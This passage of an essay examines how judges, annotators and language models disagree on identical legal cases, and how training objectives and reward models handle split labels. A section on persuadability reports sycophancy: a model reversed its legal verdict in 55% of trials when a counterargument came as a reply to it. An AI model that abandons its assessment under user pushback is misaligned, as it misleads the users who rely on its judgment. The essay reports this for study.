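If we weight each version equally, the table implies that two judges with the same file would have disagreed about a third of the time. A predictor that had no information about the judge and always gave the more common answer for each version would have been right about 78% of the time, while one that always gave the legally correct answer would have been right only 61% of the time. The 78% is probably a little too high, because it relies on picking the majority answer after seeing the results from about eight judges per version. But the remaining 22 points can't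 be due to a fact that some judges knew and others didn't.

The decisions also follow a pattern that neither of the researchers' hypotheses predicted. In all four South Dakota versions, most judges chose Nebraska law. Across the experiment, only 31% of judges applied the Kansas cap, although it was the correct answer for 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. If so, some of the apparent randomness comes from a shared view about damages caps that a predictor could learn.

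Whether these judges made mistakes depends on what the law required. South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgment, so judges who chose Nebraska law there may have used their discretion legitimately. This defence is harder to make in Wyoming, where two-thirds of the judges in one version ignored a clear rule about the place of the accident.

Experiments of this kind leave out much of what happens in court. The judges read short briefs written by the researchers, couldn't question a lawyer, and knew that nobody would gain or lose anything from their decisions. Real advocacy might reduce disagreement by exposing a bad argument, or increase it by raising more points to dispute. Judges might also read the precedents more carefully when deciding real cases. The experiments are good evidence that judges can disagree about identical files, but the disagreement rates may not hold in real courtrooms.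 The rates also apply only to the questions the researchers chose, which are not a random sample of any court's cases.

### Whether one judge would decide the same way twice

Each judge in these experiments decided once, so a 60–40 split could have two explanations. Perhaps 60% of judges would always affirm and the rest would always reverse, or perhaps every judge has a 60% chance of affirming on any given day. A predictor that isn't told who the judge is can't do better than 60% accuracy in either case, but learning the judge's name would help only in the first.

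To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to give the same judge the same file twice. The judge would probably remember it, so most of the evidence is indirect. In the best-known study, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) looked at about 1,100 rulings by Israeli judges, mainly on parole. The share decided in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier choice of refusing.

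Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the order of the cases wasn't random, because prisoners without lawyers, who seldom succeed, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 Glöckner showed with simulations that, because favourable rulings take longer, some of the decline could also arise if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break.

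Even if judges do become stricter during a session, the study can't show how many of the refused prisoners would have won an hour earlier, because it compares different prisoners at different times of day. The Texas bail study has a similar limitation, since the cases it matched may have differed in ways the database didn't record. Rachlinski and Wistrich found no usable estimate of how many cases are affected by politics, prejudice or other misjudgments, and they warn that researchers tend to look for judges' failings.

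### What a hard case feels like

If judges could tell when a case was close, researchers could find the uncertain cases by asking one judge how difficult each case was, instead of having dozens of judges decide it. Sheppard, Coenen and Moshirnia (2026) tested this idea in two studies, one with laypeople and one with judges. Participants decided cases and rated how difficult each one was.

The difficulty ratings were closely related to how the group had voted. On average, people found a case easier when a larger share of the group voted as they did. If nine people out of ten vote for the plaintiff, those nine will tend to find the case easy, while the one who votes for the defendant will tend to find it very hard. Someone who finds a case unusually difficult may therefore be about to take a position that nearly everyone else would reject.

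One possible reason is that people in a small minority see the strength of the opposing argument, but something else in the case leads them to decide the other way. Whatever the reason, one judge's sense of difficulty is a poor estimate of how evenly a court would divide. It could still help a researcher who also knows how the judge voted, because a vote the judge found easy is more likely to be the majority view.

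### Students and Strasbourg judgments

*Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) compared 41 final-year students with the European Court of Human Rights, rather than with each other. The students classified the court's judgments about the right to a fair trial. For each case, they first read the circumstances and chose "violation" or "no violation", then read the section on the relevant law and chose again. They had two hours of training and eight hours for the task, and classified about 44 cases each on average.

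| Group | Students | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science students | 11 | 49% |
| Law students without human rights training | 20 | 53% |
| Law students with relevant training or experience | 10 | 48% |
| All | 41 | 51% |

Reading the relevant law raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%, still below the 60% that always answering "violation" would have achieved. Giving some students a structured model of how the court reasons made no significant difference either. Mumford and colleagues conclude that descriptions of the facts are not enough for accurate classification, whatever the reader's legal background.

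The low scores have other explanations. The students' accuracy and their MCC of 0.09 imply that they answered "violation" in only about a third of cases, so they evidently didn't know how often the court finds one. A lawyer who practises in Strasbourg would know this, and a classifier learns it from its training data. The students' MCC also rose slightly, from 0.05 to 0.13, after they saw eight practice cases with their verdicts, so some of their error was probably reducible with the same text. Mumford and colleagues say that true experts might do much better.

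Models have also extracted more information from facts sections than these students did. The best model of Chalkidis and colleagues scored well above its baseline, though that test covered many human rights and the wording of the facts may have revealed some results. Fair-trial cases seem to be harder for models too, since the standard classifier that Steging and Zbiegień trained on them did only a little better than the students. The facts in fair-trial judgments may well be a weak guide to the result, but the students' scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

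The experiment could also have measured disagreement among the students directly. Mumford and colleagues report how often the students matched the court but not how often they matched each other. If most students gave the same wrong answer in a case, they probably shared a misunderstanding about the court. If they divided evenly, the text may have given them little basis for choosing an answer.

### Language models on the bench

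A language model can decide the same case many times without remembering its previous answers, so researchers can measure how much a single decider varies. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each of the four versions of the war crimes appeal 25 times. The trial judgment and precedents were too long for the model, so it read summaries of them.

GPT-4o upheld the conviction 98% of the time when the precedent supported it and about 76% of the time when the precedent pointed the other way. The defendant's character made no significant difference. This was the opposite of what the judges had done, but it resembled the behaviour of 91 American law students who had decided the same case for Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*

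Posner and Saran then repeated the experiment 14 times with other models and settings. In 12 of these, the model was closer to the students than to the judges. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that could read the full documents, was a worse substitute for these judges than GPT-4o. Across the four versions, its affirmance rates differed from the judges' by nearly 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o.

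GPT-4o was also asked to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It predicted 17 or 18 (68% or 72%) for every version of the case, while the share of real judges who upheld it ranged from 40% to 100%. The model may have relied on the tendency of appeals courts to affirm. It could not have learned from judges' published reasons that a remorseful defendant would do so much better.

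*Silicon Formalism*, published in November 2026, repeats the car accident experiment with GPT-5. Posner and Saran ran each of the eight versions 25 times with the complete materials. In all 200 runs, GPT-5 applied the law that the researchers considered correct. Gemini 3 Pro also did so every time. If used to predict the decisions of the 61 judges, GPT-5's answers would have been right only 52% of the time.

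Posner and Saran are cautious about calling this a victory for the models, even though the models followed the law and the judges often didn't. Some legal theorists think that judges are right to depart from formal rules to avoid unjust results, and on that view GPT-5's perfect score is a weakness. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard always requires the law of the friends' home state. If it doesn't, GPT-5 gave the same answer 100 times out of 100 to a question that the law left open.

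The 200 runs are also very different from 200 judges, who differ in experience and values. The runs vary only because one model generates text with some randomness. Agreement between them measures that model's consistency, much as asking one judge repeatedly would measure that judge's consistency.

### When a model changes its verdict

Models are less steady on harder questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had divided two to one. Another model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names to make the case harder for the tested models to recognise. The researchers then put each question to the three models 20 times, with identical wording and the settings that should produce the least random variation.

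| Model | Questions on which its verdict varied | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how the models weighed the arguments. In a case about free speech in advertising, for example, the same model gave conflicting answers about whether a restriction went further than necessary. This looks like the disagreement among reasonable judges who apply a vague standard.

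But the three models' verdicts mostly changed on different questions, when they should have changed on the same ones if a changing verdict were a sign of an open legal question. All three models varied on 24 of the 500 questions, about twice the 11 or 12 we would expect by chance, and the correlations between the models' stability were only 0.12 to 0.18.

The likely technical causes are also unrelated to law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that computers may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, or that different servers may handle the same request. Such a tiny difference could change the verdict only if the model was close to balanced at some point in its reasoning. That balance reflects how the model weighs the arguments, which may not match how lawyers would weigh them.

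A better test would also include questions with clear answers. If a model's answers varied on half of the divided appeals but almost never on settled questions, that variation would carry some information about the law. This dataset doesn't allow that comparison because every question in it had divided the judges.

### How far advocates can move a model

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studies how verdicts depend on the parties' arguments. It uses 15 appeals on which judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. Twenty model set-ups acted as judges in about 24,000 trials, each time reading the facts and one argument from each side.

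The stronger advocate in each pair won between 58 and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge model. The researchers assigned sides at random, so every advocate would have won half of its cases if the judge model had ignored the arguments. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Some of this influence is desirable. Courts hear both sides partly because a good argument may point out something the judge had missed. An advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case did slightly better than an otherwise identical advocate without it, so legal content mattered at least a little. But it isn't obvious which arguments deserved to win. Two law graduates agreed on which argument was more persuasive in only 100 of the 180 pairs they compared.

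The order of the arguments, by contrast, is legally irrelevant. Suttle and Lillis reran some of the trials with the parties and their arguments in reverse order, and the verdict changed in 11 to 58% of them. The table gives results for five of the judge models.

| Judge model | Average win rate of stronger advocate | Verdict changed when order was reversed | Verdict changed after hearing only the opposing side | Consistency without arguments |
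|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, long reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% | 93% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 69% | 24% | 74% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 70% | 26% | 93% | 94% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% | 72% |

The last column shows how often a model gave its usual verdict when it read only the facts and the legal question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 97% of the time, but reversing the order of the arguments changed its verdict in 18% of trials, so random variation probably doesn't explain most of those changes. However, a model's verdicts may vary more when it also reads two good arguments. Suttle and Lillis could have measured random variation more directly by repeating the same arguments in the same order.

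GPT-5 nano responded little to better advocacy (first column), but its other results suggest that it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. It changed its verdict 82% of the time after hearing only the opposing side, and reversing the order changed its verdict more often than if it had decided each trial by coin toss. So a low response to better advocacy may come from a firm view of the case or from a failure to understand the arguments.

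The way a researcher poses the question can also matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of trials when the prompt presented the facts together with an argument for the opposite side. It changed its verdict in 55% when the same argument came as a reply to its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. The law and the argument were the same in both setups, so the extra changes can't be evidence that the legal question was open.

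A model changing its verdict in response to a new legal argument is better evidence of an open question than a change in response to order or phrasing. It is still weak evidence on its own, because a model that knows little about an area of law might accept almost any competent argument. The evidence would be stronger if several different models changed their verdicts for the same legal reason but not when only the order changed, and if their verdicts on questions that lawyers consider settled did not change in either situation.

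### What a steady verdict can establish

When asked each question in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's dataset 20 times, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer every time for 89% of them. Each question came from an appeal in which at least one federal judge had disagreed with two colleagues after reading the full record. The model's answers matched the court's only slightly more often than chance. Its consistency was therefore poor evidence that the law was settled or that its answer matched the court's.

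Agreement between models is more informative than repeated answers from one model, but models could agree on an answer without the law requiring it. The three models agreed with each other on 70 to 79% of the answers, well above their rate of agreement with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that this may be because the short summaries favoured one side, or because the models learned similar habits from similar training data.

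The car accident experiment separates these questions more clearly. In the Wyoming version with a Kansas accident and a sympathetic plaintiff, GPT-5 applied Kansas law every time, while two-thirds of the federal judges applied Nebraska law. The model was probably right about the rule, and its consistency fits the view that the rule was clear. But its answer would have wrongly predicted the rulings of two-thirds of those judges.

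## Training models on divided judgments

Someone who trains a model on cases like the Wyoming car accident has to decide whether it should learn the rule or the judges' habits. They make part of that decision when they choose what each label records and what the training rewards.

### Four judges against three

Suppose four of the seven judges hearing a case find a violation. A classifier assigns a probability q to a violation, and training adjusts q to reduce a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. If every judge's vote serves as a label, the average loss is −(4/7) log q − (3/7) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 4/7, or about 0.57. A single soft label of 4/7 gives the same loss. If the only label is the majority's ruling, the loss is −log q, and training pushes q towards 1.

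Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more frequent. Suppose four of seven judges found a violation, and the reward is 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise. If a model answers "violation" with frequency f, its average reward is f, so it learns to give that answer every time. Rewarding it for matching one randomly chosen judge doesn't preserve the split either, because the average reward, (4/7)f + (3/7)(1 − f), still rises with f. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that when a model is rewarded for matching its own majority vote, the probability of its most common answer converges to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

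*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward that restores the probability. The model states a confidence c along with its answer. It earns 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between c and that 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. If a randomly chosen judge's vote determines what is correct, "violation" earns at most 0.33 on average, when c is 4/7, and "no violation" earns at most 0.18. The model therefore learns to answer "violation" with 57% confidence.

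| Training objective | What the model learns for this case |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on each judge's vote | 57% probability of a violation |
| Cross-entropy on the majority label | probability close to 100% |
| Reward for matching the majority | always answers "violation" |
| Reward for matching a random judge | always answers "violation" |
| Brier-type reward, random judge's vote | "violation" with 57% confidence |
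| Brier-type reward, majority label | "violation" with confidence close to 100% |

The last two rows differ because a Brier-type reward trains the model to report the probability of whatever the label records. If the label is the ruling, and the model can't tell a group of cases apart, its confidence in a violation will settle at the share of those cases that ended in one. That confidence is a forecast of the ruling, and it may be far from the share of judges who vote for a violation.

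Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. In this case, answering "violation" with 57% confidence would earn 0.57 − 0.68, or −0.11, on average, while a nonsense answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Under the Brier penalty, which never exceeds 1, the most probable answer always earns the most.

### How a reward model treats a stable split

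Developers often train chatbots on comparisons instead of verdicts. Annotators see two responses and choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that score highly. The standard reward model, Bradley–Terry, gives each response a single score r and assumes that an annotator prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB)).

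Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. The best-fitting reward model scores A above B by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The difference would be the same if every annotator were unsure and chose A 60% of the time. Because the reward model has only one scale of quality, it treats the smaller group's settled preference as random error in judging quality. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score would always give A. In practice, developers usually penalise large changes from the original chatbot, which makes the shift towards A less complete.

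The single scale can also lead to the choice of a response that is worse on average. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, each group values its favourite response at 1, the other group's favourite at 0, and a third response, C, at 0.9. The average value is 0.9 for C, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. But A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the reward model scores it highest. As *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) explains, more data doesn't fix this, because the fitted scores converge to a ranking by how often each response wins (the Borda rule), not by average benefit. The paper proposes also recording how long annotators take, because people choose more slowly when they have only a slight preference.

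Splits of this kind are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of about 10,000 and 12,000 comparisons, with three to five annotators per comparison. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of one dataset and 24% of the other, not counting comparisons in which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% and 15% of all comparisons, respectively, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. In samples the researchers read, over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Annotators differed about how long the response should be in 38 to 44% of the samples. Mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14 to 24% of the sampled disagreements.

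Reward models largely missed these divisions. One model, trained on combined scores from 1 to 5, put the chosen response 1.57 points ahead on average when annotators agreed and 1.22 points ahead when they diverged. Training on every annotator's label didn't solve the problem. Training on individual votes gave 57% in the worked example, but that result depends on the model recognising a case that will divide people, and these models had to do so for comparisons they hadn't seen. Models trained to predict a distribution of scores were better at separating divided comparisons from agreed ones, improving AUROC by 0.16 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1).

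### Models with more than one scale

Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve disagreement among annotators in training. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train and weight a small group of reward models, aiming to make the weighted share of models that prefer a response match the share of annotators who prefer it. Two models that disagree, weighted 4/7 and 3/7, would reproduce the vote of the seven judges. The researchers add models one at a time, training each on the part of the vote shares that the earlier models don't explain.

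On four datasets, groups of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that only picks a winner for each pair. That is a fairly weak baseline, since such a model has to treat every four-to-three vote as unanimous. A single Bradley–Terry model could also predict the 57% share in a four-to-three vote. The stronger reason for using several models is that each has a consistent ranking, so a developer can use each one to train a separate chatbot. The developer could then show users several answers, let them choose a perspective, or sample from the chatbots in proportion to each model's weight in the group.

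Different groups of annotators can produce the same vote shares. If 60% of annotators choose the first response in each of two comparisons, the share who chose it both times could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Halpern and colleagues therefore don't try to recover the real groups. Measuring how strongly people disagree raises a related problem. Gaussian reward models give each response an average score and a spread, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that these values can't be identified from preferences alone. For example, doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The paper adds coarse quality ratings to set the scale.

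Several newer studies report gains from methods that keep differences between annotators:

- In simulations based on a coffee-rating study, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) measured how far each method fell short of the best result for the worst-served group, where 1 is perfect. A method that took account of groups scored 1.09, while the same method with everyone pooled scored 1.23.
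- *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) found that models of clusters of like-minded annotators beat both training on majority labels and training a separate model for each annotator.
- *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its models more often predicted several separate peaks of scores when human raters disagreed more.

These methods can still end in a single answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a method can represent diverse preferences during training but then select one response as the target, discarding the other acceptable responses.

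### Predicting how people will divide

A developer who has only one label per item might ask a language model to estimate how people would have divided. Ni, Fan and colleagues tested this with 60 combinations of models and prompting methods in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025). The models predicted what share of annotators would label a text as hateful, find a particular kind of emotion in it, or prefer a chatbot's response.

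On items that divided annotators, reasoning models did better than conventional models built from the same base in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Developers had trained the reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. In judging chatbot responses, for example, the reasoning models' average error was 24 percentage points, compared with 20 for conventional models told to reason step by step.

On the divided items, both kinds of model did worse than a predictor that always answered "50%" would have done. The minority made up between a third and half of the annotators on these items, so that predictor would have been wrong by at most 17 points, and both kinds of model had a higher average error than that on all five datasets. However, the models weren't told that these items had divided people. Small models trained on thousands of repeated human labels had an average error of 9 to 11 points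 on the chatbot responses, but about 25 on hate speech.

Ni and colleagues read 40 examples in which a reasoning model and a conventional model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the written guideline and treated it as if everyone would apply it the same way. The conventional model put more emphasis on people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may therefore make a model worse at recognizing when people disagree about the answer.

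### Why calibration against the majority misleads

The usual calculation of calibration counts the majority's answer as the truth, so a model can appear poorly calibrated even when it represents the division among judges correctly. For example, a model that assigns 57% to the majority's answer in every four-to-three case would match the votes, but it would appear 43 points underconfident because its top answer would always count as correct.

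*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this problem with about 1,500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. An ideal predictor that gave the exact share of people choosing each answer had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa, an ordinary language model. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03. But the average distance between its probabilities and the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and its probabilities nearly matched the human shares on fewer items than before.

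They propose measuring that distance for each item instead. This is the right measure for describing how people divide, but it would not suit forecasting rulings, which the Strasbourg votes showed is a different goal.

The distance is also unreliable when there are few votes. If 57% of a population favours an answer, the share in a random sample of seven people will typically be off by about 19 points, compared with 5 points in a sample of 100. A model that predicted the population's share exactly would therefore often seem wrong about a panel of seven. Halpern and colleagues show that this sampling error adds the same amount to every model's average loss, so researchers can still use the observed votes to compare models.

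### Rewarding confidence and abstention

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that a model often had to answer with incomplete information.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
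| None (base model) | 40% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On other datasets, training with the ordinary reward worsened calibration, while the new reward halved the error. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this approach with a similar reward. However, every question in the experiment had one recorded answer, and the uncertainty came from missing paragraphs. The results show that a model can learn to report its uncertainty. The reward treats missing information and disagreement among informed people the same way, and the results don't show that a model can distinguish them.

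Another option is to train a model to give several answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) did this for medical diagnosis, using cases in which more than one condition was plausible. Their model's sets of three answers contained 0.79 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.62 when an ordinarily trained model was asked three times. But the first answer was correct in only 42% of cases, down from 50%. On programming problems, the first answer improved, from 29% to 49% correct. Training a model to give several answers therefore doesn't always make the first one less accurate, but the diagnosis model would have scored worse on a benchmark that counts only the first answer.

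A model could also decline to answer. If only correct answers are rewarded, declining scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the model should guess even when it is unlikely to be right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses k points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). With a 57% chance, it should answer when k is 1 and decline when k is 2. The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which the votes don't measure.

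Evaluation can discourage abstention even if training doesn't. Developers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is better. *Diverging Preferences* found that these language-model judges consistently pick a winner when people are divided, and that they unduly penalise models for refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. A developer who uses these judgments to select models will tend to choose ones that always commit to an answer.

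The reason for the uncertainty should affect what a model does instead of answering. If the case file is incomplete, the model should request the missing document. If judges with the full file would still disagree, another document won't help, and explaining the competing views would be more useful. Halpern and colleagues suggest a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, on highly contested questions. They add that refusing too often makes a system less useful and that a seemingly neutral answer can hide a bias. Courts rarely have this choice because they have to decide the cases properly before them.

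### Rules that need interpretation

Developers can avoid some disagreement between annotators by writing rules for the model to follow. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges which of two responses better follows a written principle, and its judgments become training data. But a person or model still has to interpret the principle.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) compare this with interpreting statutes in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models and asked five language models whether responses in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened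 in over 85% of them.

The researchers then told the models how to read the rules, using 12 strategies adapted from those courts apply to statutes. One was to read a rule narrowly, and another to read it broadly in light of its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was usually highest, or close to it, when the models had no such instruction. The best strategy differed from rule to rule.

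Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. On a scale where an even split scores 1, average disagreement about a rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.41 to 0.03. The researchers measured this with one model that applied each of the 12 strategies in turn. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning in the best versions. However, one rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning it. A response about cooking satisfies the new version but arguably not the original. Some of the new agreement may therefore come from weaker requirements rather than clearer wording.

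He et al. use disagreement among reasonable interpreters to approximate the uncertainty in the rules themselves. This works only if the interpreters are competent. Five models can disagree because one has misread the conversation, so their disagreement may be weak evidence that the rules are uncertain, as changes in a model's verdict on an appeal were weak evidence that the law was open.

Longer documents have similar problems. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's model specification, a detailed public description of how its models should behave, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models from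 four companies gave substantially different kinds of response to over 70,000 of the requests.

Three of the twelve models, including one of OpenAI's, then read the full specification and judged whether responses from OpenAI's five models complied with it. Each pair of evaluators agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa for the three, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the principles. When OpenAI's five models had given very different responses to a request, all five failed the check 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% when their responses were similar. Zhang and colleagues take such shared failures as a sign that the specification contradicts itself, and they found examples that support this. Some of the failures could also come from a weakness the five models share. The researchers designed the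 requests to create conflicts, so the disagreement rates don't apply to everyday use.

More precise definitions can help. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave the same detailed definitions of harmful content to three human annotators and three recent models. The models were unanimous more often than the annotators in all three categories of harm. Some of the human disagreement was plainly error, because annotators had filed a conversation under one category when several applied. But the models' agreement could reflect similar training, so it doesn't establish that they applied the definitions correctly.

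### What the label should record

A developer has at least four reasonable aims when judgments conflict, and each calls for different labels.

One option is to train the model to reproduce the spread of views, using the share of people who chose each answer as the label, preferably with a record of who chose what. This suits a model that forecasts votes or warns users that a question is contested, and it keeps minority views that a single label would erase. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some content unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. But the spread also includes mistakes and prejudice. If a model decided asylum cases by sampling from the range of decisions New York's immigration judges would make, the outcomes would depend on chance.

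Following the majority requires only one label per case and gives everyone the same answer. It can also improve accuracy, because if people are usually right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more often than a typical member. Similarly, a panel's ruling can be easier to predict than its judges' votes. The benefit disappears when people share the same error. In the Wyoming case where most judges applied the wrong state's law, a majority label would teach a model to ignore the rule. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, reviews earlier research that reports majorities can also be systematically wrong about harm to a group that few annotators belong to.

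A developer might instead take labels from a legitimate procedure. A four-to-three ruling would then get the same label as a unanimous one, because both bind the parties, and the label would change only if a higher court reversed the ruling. The equivalent for AI would be rules from a process people have reason to accept. A fair process can give rules authority but still leave their meaning unsettled. "Collective Constitutional AI" describes an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults proposed principles for Anthropic's models and cast over 38,000 votes on them. The results included vague principles, such as choosing the "most acceptable" response, and several that conflicted.

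Finally, a developer can seek the right answer and treat disagreement as error. Experts would study each case, write down their reasons and label it, and a split vote would prompt another look. This is the best approach for careless mistakes, and it fits the view that even hard cases have a right answer. But the experts may disagree too, and if the law is indeterminate, a single label records a choice as if it were the right answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies a similar problem in preference training, where it is unclear what it means to align a model with "the people" when they want different things.

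A dataset can serve more than one of these aims if it stores the individual votes, the official outcome and the reasons separately. If it stores only the majority outcome, researchers cannot recover the individual votes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore recommends that developers publish each annotator's preferences. One of the datasets in *Diverging Preferences* originally contained only average scores, so researchers could not study the disagreement in it until its creators released the individual scores.

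### Why a prediction doesn't justify a ruling

A judge might treat an accurate model's prediction as a reason to decide a case the same way. Bex and Prakken (2021) argue against this in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*. The judge can see particular features of a case that the model's overall score doesn't reflect, just as a generalization about Italians liking pasta doesn't account for the Italian with a pasta allergy in Prakken's example.

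A predictor might also be right in nearly all clear cases and wrong in many hard ones. To know how far to trust it, the judge has to work out whether a case is clear or hard, which requires most of the legal analysis. A well-calibrated model that gave a separate probability for each case would be more useful than one with only an overall score. Bex and Prakken's main conclusion is that only a legal justification for the prediction should matter to the judge. This would still hold for a well-calibrated model, because even an accurate probability that other judges would find a violation isn't a legal reason for finding one.

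In a second paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken consider what would happen if every judge had to follow the model. Judges would all decide the same case the same way. The model's accuracy would rise to 100%, even if it had learned from wrong decisions, because the benchmark would then measure whether judges followed the model.

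They accept one argument for relying on predictions. If research showed that judges made fewer errors by always following a model, a legal system could choose to rely on the model, much as a bank uses statistics to reduce its total losses on loans. But this would put the long-run error rate ahead of justice in the individual case, and they think most legal procedures put the individual case first. The research would also need a way to identify errors other than by comparing decisions with past rulings.

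A judge may be unsure for reasons that votes don't show. In *The Uncertain Judge*, Cox (2023) imagines a judge who knows the facts, the law and every theory of how judges should decide cases, but isn't sure which theory is correct. Cox argues that simply following the most probable theory can be irrational, because the theories may also differ on how bad a mistake would be.

Suppose a judge has 60% confidence in a theory on which the claim should fail but granting it would be a minor mistake, with a loss of 1. The judge has 40% confidence in another theory on which the claim should succeed and refusing it would be a grave injustice, with a loss of 10. Refusing has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and granting has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the judge should grant the claim despite thinking it should probably fail. But this result depends on putting both theories' losses on the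 same scale. If the second theory's loss were 1 instead of 10, refusing would be better. Cox doesn't claim to know how to compare losses across theories, and some philosophers think it is impossible.

A model trained on this judge's vote would learn to predict "grant" and might treat it as evidence that the judge thought the claim was legally strong. The label would also have to record the judge's confidence in the claim, as a percentage, and what the judge thought was at stake, because the judge could honestly report 40% and still grant the claim.

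### Courts can settle a question

Judges differ from annotators in that their majority vote legally decides a dispute. When a court divides four to three, the losing party has to comply, even if three judges thought it should have won, and other courts may have to follow the decision. A different panel might well have ruled the other way, but the judgment is still binding.

When annotators split four to three, the majority doesn't have a court's authority to settle the question. If the wider population divides in the same proportion, another group of seven would produce the opposite majority about 35% of the time, and neither group has a better claim to decide. Annotators usually don't publish reasons, face appeals or hear arguments from the people their choices affect. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that most developers say little about how they recruit or train annotators.

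He et al. point out that legal systems also have ways to keep interpretation consistent over time. Judges follow precedent, higher courts correct lower ones, and legislatures can rewrite statutes that courts find unclear. In their account, Constitutional AI has no comparable safeguards. When the models that apply a rule disagree, whichever reading enters the training data shapes the final system, and there may be no record that anyone chose it.

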